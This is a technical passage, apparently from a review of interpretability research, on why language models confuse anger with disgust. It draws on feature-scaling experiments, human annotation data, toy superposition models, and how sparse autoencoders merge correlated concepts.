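Shu and colleagues obtained better results by learning a separate multiplier for each feature than by amplifying a whole set. Training rewards correct emotion labels and penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions. It also penalises multipliers that differ from 1, so most features stay close to their normal strength.

This method raised the F1 for disgust from 0.42 to 0.68 and for surprise from 0.32 to 0.47, averaged over the seven models. The average over all six emotions rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The multipliers also raised the average by 0.08 to 0.13 in every model on a balanced set of 1,332 texts without the words and phrases most closely tied to a label, so the improvement did not depend only on those words.

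The first version lists the largest changes the multipliers made in Gemma-2-2B. Training strengthened the feature for power dynamics and social interactions by about half, weakened one for expressions of anger by about a fifth, and reduced one described as "instances of intense emotional states" to 0.65 of its normal strength. The last change suggests that a shared feature may cause some of the confusion, because such a feature could easily be active for both anger and disgust and favour anger. But training adjusted all the features together to improve results for all six emotions, so the multiplier alone is not enough to identify which mistakes the change corrected.

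In the first version, the F1 for disgust in Gemma-2-2B reached 0.58 with one training example of each of the six emotions, and only 0.59 with 400 examples of each. Six short texts are too few to teach a model the difference between anger and disgust, so the model must already have represented most of the information it needed and given it too little weight.

Selecting features by ablation also helped less than one might expect. For comparison, the first version scaled the most active features in each layer without testing whether they affected the answer. In Gemma-2-2B this raised disgust to only 0.53, against 0.68 for the features selected by ablation. But the gap was smaller in Gemma-2-9B, at 0.67 against 0.71, and in Llama the most active features did slightly better, at 0.70 against 0.68. Scaling randomly chosen features changed nothing, but that is a weak control because most features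 in a dictionary are inactive on any given token, so multiplying their activations by 1.5 has no effect.

### Why better scores do not settle the cause

All of this shows that the support for disgust was too weak relative to the support for anger, but not that sharing made it weak. In the tablecloth example, strengthening the disgust feature from 0.3 to 0.5 corrects the answer without changing the shared feature. Adding 0.2 to the score for "disgust" on every text would also correct it. A repair can therefore succeed whether the cause was harmful sharing, weak specific features or a general bias toward the word "anger".

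Results from *few-shot prompting* point towards the last of these. Shu and colleagues added some solved examples to the prompt, without editing the model's activations, and the F1 for disgust rose from 0.42 to 0.55, about half the gain from learned scaling. If a few examples can correct so many mistakes, part of the problem is probably how the model uses the labels. This is not conclusive, because the examples also change the activations and could in principle make the shared features less active.

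F1 can also improve when a model only moves the boundary between two answers. Suppose a model labels a text as disgust only when g is below −1. Moving that threshold to zero may correct many disgust texts while mislabeling a few anger texts, and so improve the scores for both emotions, even though the model separates them no better. It would be useful to know how often a randomly chosen disgust text has a lower g than a randomly chosen anger text, since this does not depend on the threshold. If learned scaling raised this frequency, it would have made the emotions more distinct.

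The results with other prompts suggest that some of the gain comes from moving the boundary, which fixes some mistakes but causes others. Shu and colleagues learned the multipliers with one prompt and tested them with three rewordings of it. Disgust improved in all seven models, but anger got worse in four. The losses were small in Llama and the base version of Gemma 3 4B. But in the base version of Gemma 3 12B, disgust rose from 0.59 to 0.70 while anger fell from 0.66 to 0.54. In its chat version, anger fell from 0.59 to 0.50, joy and sadness each lost 0.12, and the average over all six emotions fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

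Comparing models does not settle the question either. With the three other prompts and no scaling, the F1 for disgust is 0.26 in Gemma-2-2B, where the overlap is large, and 0.59 in both Gemma 3 12B models, where it is small. We would expect this difference if sharing caused the mistakes, but the larger models are also better at recognising emotions in general, and their SAEs come from a different generation.

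### Texts that express both emotions

A text labelled disgust may also express anger. The host, for example, may well be disgusted by the tablecloth and angry with the guest. In that case "anger", counted so far as a mistake, is one of two correct answers, and features that respond to both emotions are responding correctly.

People often mark anger and disgust in the same text. For *Annotation, Modelling and Analysis of Fine-Grained Emotions* (Schuff, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), six students labeled 4,868 tweets. At least three students labeled each tweet, and they could choose any number of emotions. At least one student marked disgust in 2,183 tweets, and 1,983 of these (91%) were also marked for anger, though not necessarily by the same student. When a label counted only if most of a tweet's annotators chose it, 334 of 440 disgust tweets (76%) were also labeled as anger, compared with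 29% of all tweets.

The *odds ratio* measures how closely two labels go together. By the looser rule, 1,983 tweets marked for disgust were also marked for anger and 200 were not, so the odds of an anger mark were about 9.9. Among tweets not marked for disgust, 919 were marked for anger and 1,766 were not, so the odds were 0.52. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a ratio of 19. By the majority rule, the ratio is 10. The next highest ratios for any pair of emotions are 5.9 (anger and sadness) by the looser rule and 3.7 (anticipation and trust) by the majority rule.

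Three quarters of the tweets labelled as disgust by majority rule also express anger, but only about a quarter of the anger tweets express disgust. If accounts of emotional experiences follow the same pattern, a typical disgust text should activate many of the features for anger, plus some that are not shared with anger. The overlap estimated for Gemma-2-2B is similarly lopsided, although the selection method may account for part of the imbalance.

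There are good reasons not to apply these percentages directly to the emotion study. The tweets came from a collection of opinions for and against controversial causes, where people often express contempt for their opponents but rarely write about disgust at something like a spoiled pistachio. The students also disagreed a good deal about disgust. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between pairs of students, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.30 for disgust, compared with 0.28 to 0.49 for anger.

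Better evidence comes from a collection that Shu and colleagues used. In *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) asked people to complete sentences such as "I felt disgust when". They hid the emotion word and asked five readers per text to choose the writer's emotion from a list of seven. Readers of the English disgust texts chose anger 25% of the time. At least three of the five readers chose disgust for only 84 of the 143 texts.

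Human readers thus make the same mistake as the language models, and on some of the same texts. Their mistakes cannot come from an SAE and need not come from superposition either. Troiano and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that gives each word its own weight. The emotions the readers found hard to recognise in English tended to be hard for the classifier too (rank correlation 0.75). Some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the texts.

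In the German half of the experiment, where the word was "Ekel", at least three readers recognised it in 130 of the 143 texts, with no comparable confusion with anger. Troiano and colleagues attribute the difference to the words themselves, because German writers described mostly physical repulsion, while English writers also used "disgust" for conduct that offended them. These two uses match the two clusters of disgust features in Gemma-2-2B, one for contamination and one for people's behaviour. If the meaning of the English word is the problem, the models should make most of their mistakes on texts about offensive conduct. They should also do better on the German texts, which would be fairly easy to test.

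The writers' own labels do not rule out mixed emotions. A person who has to describe an event that caused disgust has no chance to add that it also caused anger. Schuff and colleagues similarly noted, when they presented their study, that one typically cannot tell from writers' own labels that a text expresses several emotions. Shu and colleagues' filtering of EXPRESS does not solve this problem, because no filter can find a second emotion that a writer could not report.

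The human evidence also weakens Shu and colleagues' argument that the bias towards anger comes from the models, since English readers regularly mistake disgust for anger too. The bias could be reasonable. By majority vote, anger was about three times as common as disgust in the tweets (1,388 cases against 440). A reader who expected these proportions would start out favouring anger by ln(1,388/440), or about 1.15 logits, and would need fairly strong evidence of disgust to overcome this.

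### Removing only the shared features

The most direct test of the causal claim would be to ablate the features that anger and disgust share, leave those specific to each emotion intact, and see whether the model confuses the two less often. The ablation should cover all layers at once, because if several of the shared features in Gemma-2-2B are copies of one concept in successive layers, removing only one copy may have little effect.

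The texts need labels for more than one emotion, so that researchers can separate those expressing only disgust, only anger, or both. The discarded part of EXPRESS may contain suitable texts. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), which introduced the collection, counted 52,632 emotion words in 33,697 posts, an average of about 1.6 per post. But the posts are long, and two emotions in one post may concern different events. It would be safer to use short texts and have a large group of readers rate each one separately for anger and for disgust.

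If the shared features cause the mistakes, removing them should lower g on the texts that express only disgust and make "anger" a less common answer there. If instead the specific disgust features are too weak, or the model is biased toward the word "anger", removing the shared features should change g little. If the mistakes come from mixed emotion, they should be rare on these texts, and the shared features should be active mainly on texts that readers consider both angry and disgusted.

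Counting wrong "anger" answers would not be enough, because the count can fall when the model stops recognising either emotion. In the tablecloth example, removing the shared feature lowers "anger" to 0 and "disgust" to 0.3, only just ahead of the four other emotions, so with a little noise the model might answer "sadness". Measuring the change in g avoids this problem. A narrower edit could also keep the feature's support for both emotions and remove only its preference for anger. In the example, this means lowering its effect on "anger" from 2.0 to 1.6, after which "disgust" leads by 0.3 and joy remains far behind.

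The experiment would also need a control, because any large edit to the activations can change an answer. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) removes the part of an activation that lies along a set of emotion directions, and compares the loss of accuracy with that from 50 random removals, adjusted to be the same size on each text. It counts only the additional loss as an effect of emotion. A similar control could be used for anger and disgust, with equally large removals of other active features, including some that are specific to anger. Removing anger-specific features should also reduce the number of "anger" answers, so removing the shared features would have to do more than that to show that they cause the mistakes.

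Even a clear result would not show whether the language model uses one direction for both emotions or two directions that the SAE has merged into one feature. Ablating the feature would remove the signal for both emotions in either case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need networks or data whose true features they already know.

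## Small networks with known concepts: why related concepts are stored close together

Researchers can build a small network whose concepts they choose, then read each concept's direction from the weights. Because no SAE is involved, these networks show how compression alone arranges related concepts.

### Related concepts in the first toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of d numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than d, and then restore the original list. Each number in the list represents one concept, and most are zero. The network uses the same direction in the m-dimensional space to store a concept and to read it back. Training reduces the squared error of the restored list.

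When the concepts are rare and unrelated, training spreads their directions apart, as in the pentagon. A ReLU at the output removes much of the remaining interference. If two directions point away from each other, activating one concept makes the other's value negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too. On this account, interference is noise, and the best arrangement keeps all the directions well apart.

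That gives no reason to expect anger and disgust to be close, but the same study also tested concepts that always occur together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the network placed the partners at right angles. With three pairs, there was no room for this, so the six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the concepts became more frequent, partners began to merge. For a merged pair a and b, the network stored only the combination (a + b)/√2 and lost the difference between them. Partners stayed separate in all three pairs when each pair was active on at most about 5% of inputs, and merged in all three at 25% to 50%. Concepts that never occurred together ended up opposite each other, where their interference was negative and therefore harmless.

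A larger network had 10 dimensions for two groups of 10 concepts, and the concepts in each group became active together. Within a group, the directions were nearly at right angles, so most of the interference was between the groups. If language models worked like this, anger would interfere mainly with concepts that hardly ever accompany it, and very little with disgust. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Their groups were also unusually clear-cut, whereas a real word occurs with many others to varying degrees.

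### How one concept changes the reading of another

Let zᵢ be the true value of concept i, and wᵢ its direction. The network's reading of the concept is

ẑᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² zᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) zⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. The first term is the signal, which comes from the concept itself. The second is the interference from other active concepts, and bᵢ is the bias.

Suppose that anger and disgust have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, and that the bias for anger is −0.5. The network then reads anger as follows:

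| The text expresses | Signal | Interference | Bias | Reading of anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust alone | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Anger alone | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Without the bias, the network's anger reading for a purely disgusted text would be half its full value. The bias removes this false reading, but it also halves the anger reading for a text that is only angry. When a text expresses both emotions, the interference from disgust exactly offsets that loss, so the overlap helps.

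Whether storing two concepts close together reduces a network's error depends on how often they occur together. Suppose a network has only one dimension for both anger and disgust. If it stores them in opposite directions, it recovers either emotion perfectly when only one is present, but the two cancel when both are present, giving a squared error of 2. If it stores them in the same direction, it recovers either emotion alone as half anger and half disgust, giving a squared error of 0.5, and recovers both correctly when they occur together. Storing them in the same direction gives a smaller total error when more than a fifth of the texts containing either emotion contain both.

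However, correlation alone does not determine how close together concepts are stored. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that concepts which often occur together may need separate directions or may benefit from similar ones, depending on the data and the training objective.

### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial concepts with words. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out prepositions and other very common words. Each sample is a list of ones and zeros showing only which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The training set had about 1.6 million samples.

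The network that restores these lists has the same design as Elhage and colleagues'. It is an autoencoder that compresses 10,000 words into a few hundred or a thousand dimensions, so it stands in for the language model, which has to compress its concepts. Researchers use an SAE for the opposite job, to unpack those concepts.

The network restores many words better when other words are present, so interference is not only noise. When the input contains only "Christmas", the network outputs 0.2 for it instead of the correct value of 1. In real text, words such as "December" and "day" raise this output, and the result is better than for "Christmas" alone in 81% of the validation samples that contain "Christmas". When these other words appear without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias keep its output low.

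Words connected with the Beatles depend on context even more. Prieto and colleagues measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect restoration and 0 for guesses no better than always guessing the average. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² is close to zero when each word stands alone and above 0.5 in real samples. For "Beatles" itself, context again improves the reading in 81% of the samples that contain the word. The network restores the word largely from the words that usually appear with it. This saves space, but a word like "Christmas" gets a weaker reading in an unusual context.

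### Why overlap needs less weight

If the network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each word's signal has to come from its own direction. That signal is ‖wᵢ‖² zᵢ, so every direction needs a length of about 1, and the squared lengths add up to about d, the number of words.

If two words always occur together, the network can give them the same direction with a squared length of 0.5. Half of each word's reading then comes from the word itself and half from its partner, so both readings are correct. The two squared lengths add up to 1, whereas separate directions would need a total of 2.

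Prieto and colleagues extend this to thousands of words. If all the words' values vary along no more than m independent patterns, a network with m dimensions can store the patterns and restore every word from them. With values measured from their averages, the interference on word i is then

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) zᵢ

which is exactly the part of the reading that the word's own signal leaves out. The squared lengths add up to m. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000, compared with about 10,000 for filtering. An average word would supply a tenth of its own reading and its companions the rest.

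This difference matters because *weight decay*, a common training method that penalises large weights, favours the solution with smaller weights. A tight limit on the number of dimensions favours it too. Real text doesn't follow so few patterns exactly, and the leftover variation causes errors that the ReLU can partly filter out. Helpful interference and filtering can therefore work together, even for a single word. Prieto and colleagues can't yet fully explain when each one dominates.

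A simpler experiment used 12 artificial "months", in which neighbouring months tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and filtered out the interference. With twelve, it gave each month its own direction. The data were the same throughout, so the circle depended on the shortage of dimensions as well as on the correlations.

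### Clusters of words and a circle of months

With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, related words formed distinct clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when training included weight decay. Prieto and colleagues saw the clusters on two-dimensional maps drawn with a method called UMAP, and two other methods produced similar ones. A network trained on a different text collection, OpenWebText, also formed clusters.

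A word can be in the right cluster even when the network reconstructs it poorly. Words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered by meaning. In the 200-dimensional network, where many words were only partly reconstructed, the science words split into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The network positions a rare word according to the words it appears with before it has room to represent the word accurately. A concept's position near related concepts on a map is therefore poor evidence that a model represents it well.

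The months of the real calendar also form a circle. In Wikipedia, "January" occurs more often with "December" and "February" than with "August", and the network's directions for the twelve months follow the same order. The directions for seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they occur with.

Prieto and colleagues tested whether recovering the months requires the network's ReLU. They trained a separate linear decoder, which can only add and subtract weighted activations, and it recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two months were at right angles. They call this *linear superposition*. In *non-linear superposition*, only a decoder with a non-linear step such as ReLU can recover the concepts, as with the opposite pair in one dimension. Shi and colleagues calculate that no linear decoder can exceed an R² of 0.5 for two independent concepts stored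 this way, whereas a ReLU decoder approaches 1 as the concepts become rarer and reaches about 0.95 when each is active on 5% of inputs.

In a network with 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably did not reach the threshold with either decoder.

These counts don't measure how many words benefit from helpful interference. A very frequent word whose direction is nearly at right angles to all others would pass the linear test without help from the words that occur with it. A word like "Beatles" could fail the test because it needs the ReLU to prevent false alarms, even though context supplies most of its reading. Comparing a word alone with the same word in context gives better evidence, but Prieto and colleagues describe this comparison in detail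 for only a few words.

Frequency also affects which groups keep their shared structure. As the network grew, the directions for the months moved towards right angles with each other fairly early, while those for the rarer Roman numerals stayed in an ordered arrangement. If the same holds for emotions, overlap should last longest among those that are rare in a model's training data.

### Maps that exist because the model computes with them

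Concepts can also be stored close together for reasons unrelated to how often they occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict where one American city lies relative to another, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The data covered the 1,000 largest cities, and no pair appeared more than once, so there was no pattern of co-occurrence to learn. The network's representations still contained a map of the cities, and a linear probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98.

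The network can use this map to find the direction from one city to the other by subtracting their coordinates. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the coordinate directions and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%, but it fell to 22% when they removed the coordinate directions instead. They call quantities such as these coordinates *value-coding*, because the network calculates with the position along each direction. The direction for a word like "Christmas" is *presence-coding*, because it records whether the word is there.

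They suggest telling the two apart by checking whether an arrangement matches the pattern in which the concepts occur together. This test works for their cities, but it may not be enough for language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that places close together on the map also tend to occur together in text. A theory based only on how often places occur together predicts much of the arrangement of the American states in language models. A map in a language model could therefore come from co-occurrence and still be useful for calculation.

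Karkada and colleagues also found that words can share a common structure without occurring together. They took a table of how often 25,000 words from Wikipedia occur together and deleted every entry for a pair of months. Word representations built from the altered table still placed the months in a circle in the right order, because the missing information could be recovered from other words that depend on the time of year, such as "ski" and "beach". A small set of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but a set of number words was not.

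Either explanation could apply to anger and disgust. Their directions might be close because the emotions occur together or appear near the same words, such as "insult" and "cruel". Or the model might calculate how unpleasant an event is, on a scale where both emotions score high. Researchers could help distinguish these cases by removing the shared part of the two directions and testing whether the model can still judge unpleasantness.

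### What carries over to anger and disgust

People often label the same text with both anger and disgust, and this co-occurrence is the main condition for two concepts to have similar directions. A network that compresses such data can reduce its errors by treating evidence of one emotion as partial evidence of the other. We should therefore expect some overlap in a model that has learned the data well, and it need not be a defect.

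Sharing a dimension can still leave the rarer concept poorly represented. Suppose that a network has one dimension for both emotions and no bias, and that it is trained on tweets with Schuff and colleagues' majority-vote labels, of which 1,388 have anger, 440 have disgust and 334 have both. The total error is smallest when the weights are about 0.95 for anger and 0.30 for disgust. For a tweet with disgust alone, the network then outputs 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.09, for disgust, but 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29, for anger.

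No language model is this short of space. Complete merging is also hard to reconcile with the emotion study, in which a probe could distinguish anger from disgust in late layers of Gemma-2-2B. In a milder form of the effect, disgust might keep its own direction but contribute too little to the model's reading of disgust. This would fit the weak disgust features that Shu and colleagues found. Mistakes would then be most common on texts where disgust appears without the emotions that usually accompany it, such as texts about spoiled food. If mixed emotions explain the confusion instead, mistakes should be concentrated in texts about offensive conduct, so comparing the two kinds of text could distinguish the explanations.

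The experiments with words are far from explaining emotion errors. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its whole input, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token. Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. But they trained it to report which words had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task.

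The task can change how features are arranged. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to choose between classes. These networks placed pairs of features that occurred together at right angles, but in the paper's image classifiers, similar classes such as cat and dog lay closer together. The prompt in the emotion study also asks for a choice between classes, and equal support for anger and disgust does little to help make that choice.

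Prieto and colleagues found that linear decoders recovered more of the autoencoder's output when each sample covered more text, since more related words then occurred together. Their samples were much longer than the accounts in the emotion study. A language model can draw on concepts that the text never names, so word counts alone don't measure how much the context helps.

Nobody has shown that anger and disgust have similar directions in a language model because they occur together, or that this similarity causes the wrong answers. Shu and colleagues leave to future work the question of why the two feature sets fire together. One experiment would train a model on text with no passage that mentions both emotions, but Karkada and colleagues' result suggests that the similarity could remain because both emotions appear with the same other words. A more convincing experiment would vary how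 often the emotions appear in the same contexts, then measure both the angle between their directions and the number of mistakes.

Even knowing for certain why related concepts are stored close together would explain only part of the overlap in an SAE's dictionary, because an accurate SAE would still have a separate feature for each emotion. A feature that appears in the sets for both anger and disgust could accurately capture a direction for what the emotions have in common, or the SAE may have mixed two directions that the model keeps separate.

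## Artificial data with known answers: how a dictionary merges correlated concepts

Researchers can use artificial activations to test whether an SAE mixes directions that a model keeps separate. They choose the true feature directions, how often each feature is active and how often features occur together, then add up the active directions to make each activation. They then train an SAE on these activations and compare its features with the true ones. Any overlap that they did not put into the data must come from the SAE.

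### One feature for two concepts

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), who named the problem of hedging in *Feature Hedging*, began with the smallest possible case: two true features and an SAE with a single feature. The true features have directions at right angles in a space of 50 dimensions, and each has a strength of 1 when active. The first is active on 25% of inputs. With room for only one feature, the SAE should ideally represent the first true feature and ignore the second. What it learned depended on how the two were related:

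| Relation | Second active when the first is active | Second active when the first is inactive | What the SAE's feature contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The first plus some of the second, if the sparsity penalty is weak |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

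The decoder's offset c, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction, helps explain this pattern. In the independent case, the second true feature has an average strength of 0.2 whether or not the first is active. The learned offset supplied exactly this amount, so the SAE's feature did not need to include any of it. In the positively correlated case, the average is 0.1 without the first true feature and 0.2 with it. The offset can supply 0.1 everywhere, and the feature can reduce the error by adding another 0.1 whenever it fires. In the anti-correlated case, the offset can supply 0.2 and the feature can subtract 0.1.

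A stronger sparsity penalty prevented the mixing only in the positively correlated case. There, a learned feature that includes some of the second true feature's direction also responds when that true feature is active alone, and these extra activations add to the penalty. In the hierarchical case, the second true feature is never active alone, so mixing adds no such activations. In the anti-correlated case, mixing makes the learned feature fire less, so the penalty does not discourage it.

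When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second feature, so that it had one for each true feature, it recovered both perfectly, whether their correlation was positive or negative.

### Why the wrong direction has a lower error

The hierarchical case is simple enough to work out by hand. (The calculation is not Chanin and colleagues' own, but it uses one of their set-ups, in which the encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1 and there are no offsets.) The first true feature, with direction t₁, is active alone on 30% of inputs. Both are active on another 10%, and neither on the rest. The SAE's feature has the direction

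d = a t₁ + b t₂, with a² + b² = 1

It rebuilds an input x as (d · x)d, which leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − (d · x)². For the first true feature alone, this is 1 − a², or b². For both together, it is 2 − (a + b)², or 1 − 2ab. The average error over all inputs is therefore

E = 0.3b² + 0.1(1 − 2ab)

A correct feature for the first concept has a = 1 and b = 0. It reconstructs the first concept perfectly but misses the second, so the average error is 0.10. The average error is smallest, at 0.07, when a ≈ 0.96 and b ≈ 0.29. These values of a and b are also the cosines between the SAE's feature and the true directions. Compared with the correct feature, this feature raises the error on inputs with only the first concept from 0 to 0.08, but lowers the error on inputs with both from 1 to 0.45.

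Some mixing always pays here because its cost grows with b² and its benefit with b. A small share of b = 0.1 adds 0.003 to the average error through the first term and removes about 0.02 through the second. In general, if p₁ is the frequency of the first concept alone and p₁₂ that of both together, the best angle θ between the SAE's feature and the first true direction is given by

tan 2θ = 2p₁₂ / p₁

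Swapping the two frequencies, so that both concepts are active on 30% of inputs and the first alone on 10%, increases the angle from 17° to 40°. The feature then points almost midway between the concepts, and the error falls from 0.30 to 0.05.

A network makes the same compromise when it has one dimension for anger and disgust, but here the activations keep the two concepts at right angles and all the merging happens in the SAE. Penalizing the number of active features doesn't help either, since the correct and mixed features fire on the same 40% of inputs.

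### How much hedging there is in real dictionaries

An SAE trained on a language model probably has fewer features than the model has concepts. Chanin and colleagues point out that even extremely wide dictionaries seem to miss some. A language model's true features are unknown, so they looked for mixing by making a dictionary larger. If an old feature contains part of a concept that had no feature of its own, adding a feature for that concept should remove that part from the old feature.

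They trained an SAE, added 64 new features and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the new features on the same text. Let δᵢ be the difference between the direction of old feature i in the extended SAE and its direction in the copy. The *hedging degree* is

h = average over i of (‖projection of δᵢ onto the new features‖ − ‖projection of δᵢ onto 64 random directions‖)

Here the projection is the part of the change that some combination of the 64 directions could produce. Even a random change has such a part, so the second term subtracts its expected length. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, this is about √(64/2,304), or 17%, of the change's length. If an old feature moved by 0.2 entirely within the space of the new features, it would contribute 0.2 − 0.03, or about 0.17.

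Chanin and colleagues applied this measure to dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Hedging was much greater in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell steeply as width increased but never reached zero.

They also added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192 to see which old feature would change most. The new feature responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old feature that lost the largest share of its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets, but also other files. The "rel" feature had therefore contained part of the narrower concept of stylesheet links, which often appeared with its own concept.

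The value falls with width partly because of how it is calculated. Adding 64 features enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but one of 65,536 by only a thousandth. Most old features in the wide dictionary are unrelated to the new ones, so the average is low even if many old features contain parts of other missing concepts. The random directions are also a rather lenient control, because two training runs may diverge mainly along directions that the model uses a lot, and new features lie along those directions too. A small positive value in a wide dictionary is therefore weaker evidence of hedging than the large values in narrow ones.

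The emotion study's width of about 16,000 should therefore avoid the worst hedging but not all of it. We cannot tell from this how much a particular pair of concepts, such as anger and disgust, has merged.

### Too few active features

An SAE with a feature for every concept can still mix concepts if it is allowed too few active features at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from five true features at right angles, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. One of the five had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were otherwise unrelated. The SAE had five features and used *BatchTopK*, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input separately, so the average number of active features per input need not be a whole number.

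The SAE recovered all five true features with an L0 of 2 but not with an L0 of 1.8, even though training started from the correct solution. Four of the concepts were correlated with the fifth but not with one another. At an L0 of 1.8, each of their features included part of the fifth feature but no part of the other three. When the correlation with the fifth was −0.4, they included a negative part of it instead, and when there was no correlation, the features did not mix. Below an L0 of 1.7, the SAE's features hardly resembled the true ones.

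Negative mixing may affect far more features than positive mixing, because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

A larger experiment used 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned them exactly. At an L0 of 18, it mixed some of them but still got many right. At an L0 of 5, every feature was wrong to some degree, yet this dictionary had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the correct one restricted to the same number of active features (4.88).

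Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and choosing the one with the lower error. In this experiment, they would choose a dictionary that merges concepts over the correct one. Good reconstruction at a low L0 is therefore no evidence that anger and disgust have separate features.

Two theorems in the paper explain why training goes wrong. The first applies when two concepts sometimes occur together and the SAE has two features but can activate only one at a time. The SAE with the lowest error must then mix the concepts. Suppose the first concept is active alone on 40% of inputs and both are active on another 40%. A correct dictionary has an error of 0.4, while one whose first feature combines the concepts in a ratio of three to two has an error of 0.154.

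The second theorem extends this to any number of features. If some inputs contain more active concepts than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. As in the calculation above, tilting an active feature slightly towards an omitted concept lowers the error, because the error it removes is proportional to the tilt and the error it adds is proportional to the tilt squared. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

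The theorems leave out the SAE's offsets. Under their assumptions, concepts that sometimes occur together would mix even if they were statistically independent. The trained SAEs had offsets and did not mix uncorrelated concepts. The theorems show why a shortage of active features makes mixing worthwhile, but the sign of the mixing is easier to understand from the offsets, as in the case with one feature.

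Raising the L0 later does not fully repair the damage. In the experiment with 50 true features, an SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

These results can be consistent with the hedging degree changing much less with L0 than with width, because the hedging degree measures only what existing features lose when new ones are added. If two concepts already have their own features and the SAE mixes them because the L0 limit keeps it from using both at once, adding features may not separate them, and the hedging degree may not detect the mixing.

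### Mixing when the true directions overlap

In most of these experiments, the true features are at right angles, but a model that uses superposition must let many of them overlap slightly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the experiment with five true features, this time with small positive and negative cosines between their directions. They used an L0 of 1.9 because 1.8 now distorted the features too much. The results were noisier, but the SAE again mixed concepts according to the sign of their correlation.

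Interference in the model can therefore occur together with errors in the SAE, and seems to make them somewhat worse. But in the artificial data, the overlaps between the true directions were unrelated to the correlations. In the networks trained on Wikipedia words, concepts that occurred together also tended to have similar directions, which is probably closer to the case of anger and disgust. Such a pair might be harder for an SAE to separate, because one feature can represent both with less error.

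*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a way to generate larger artificial data sets with correlations and hierarchies, in which "dog", for example, can be active only when "animal" is. A useful addition would be pairs of true features with a known correlation and a known angle between them. Varying the two separately would show how much each contributes to the merging.

### Finding the right L0

Nobody knows how many concepts are active in a language model at one token, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of a wrong L0 in the dictionary itself. If many features include part of the same concept, their directions should become more similar. Their test is the average size of the cosine over all pairs of features:

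c_dec = average over i < j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

Suppose two features should be at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.3 with the same third concept. Their cosine with each other is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Taking the absolute value keeps positive and negative mixing from cancelling out.

In the experiment with 50 true features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still lowest at roughly that value when the 50 directions had to share 40 dimensions. c_dec also identified the best L0 for SAEs with only 25 features. This was about 7.6, the average number of active concepts among the 25 most frequent. The features were cleanest at that value, but they still contained parts of the concepts that the SAE had too few features to represent. Width and L0 are thus separate causes of mixing, and a narrower dictionary needs a lower L0.

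Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. They also ran more than 100 *sparse probing* tasks, which test how well a handful of features can classify labelled text, and performance peaked at about the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they put the correct L0 at around 200 to 250, while most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

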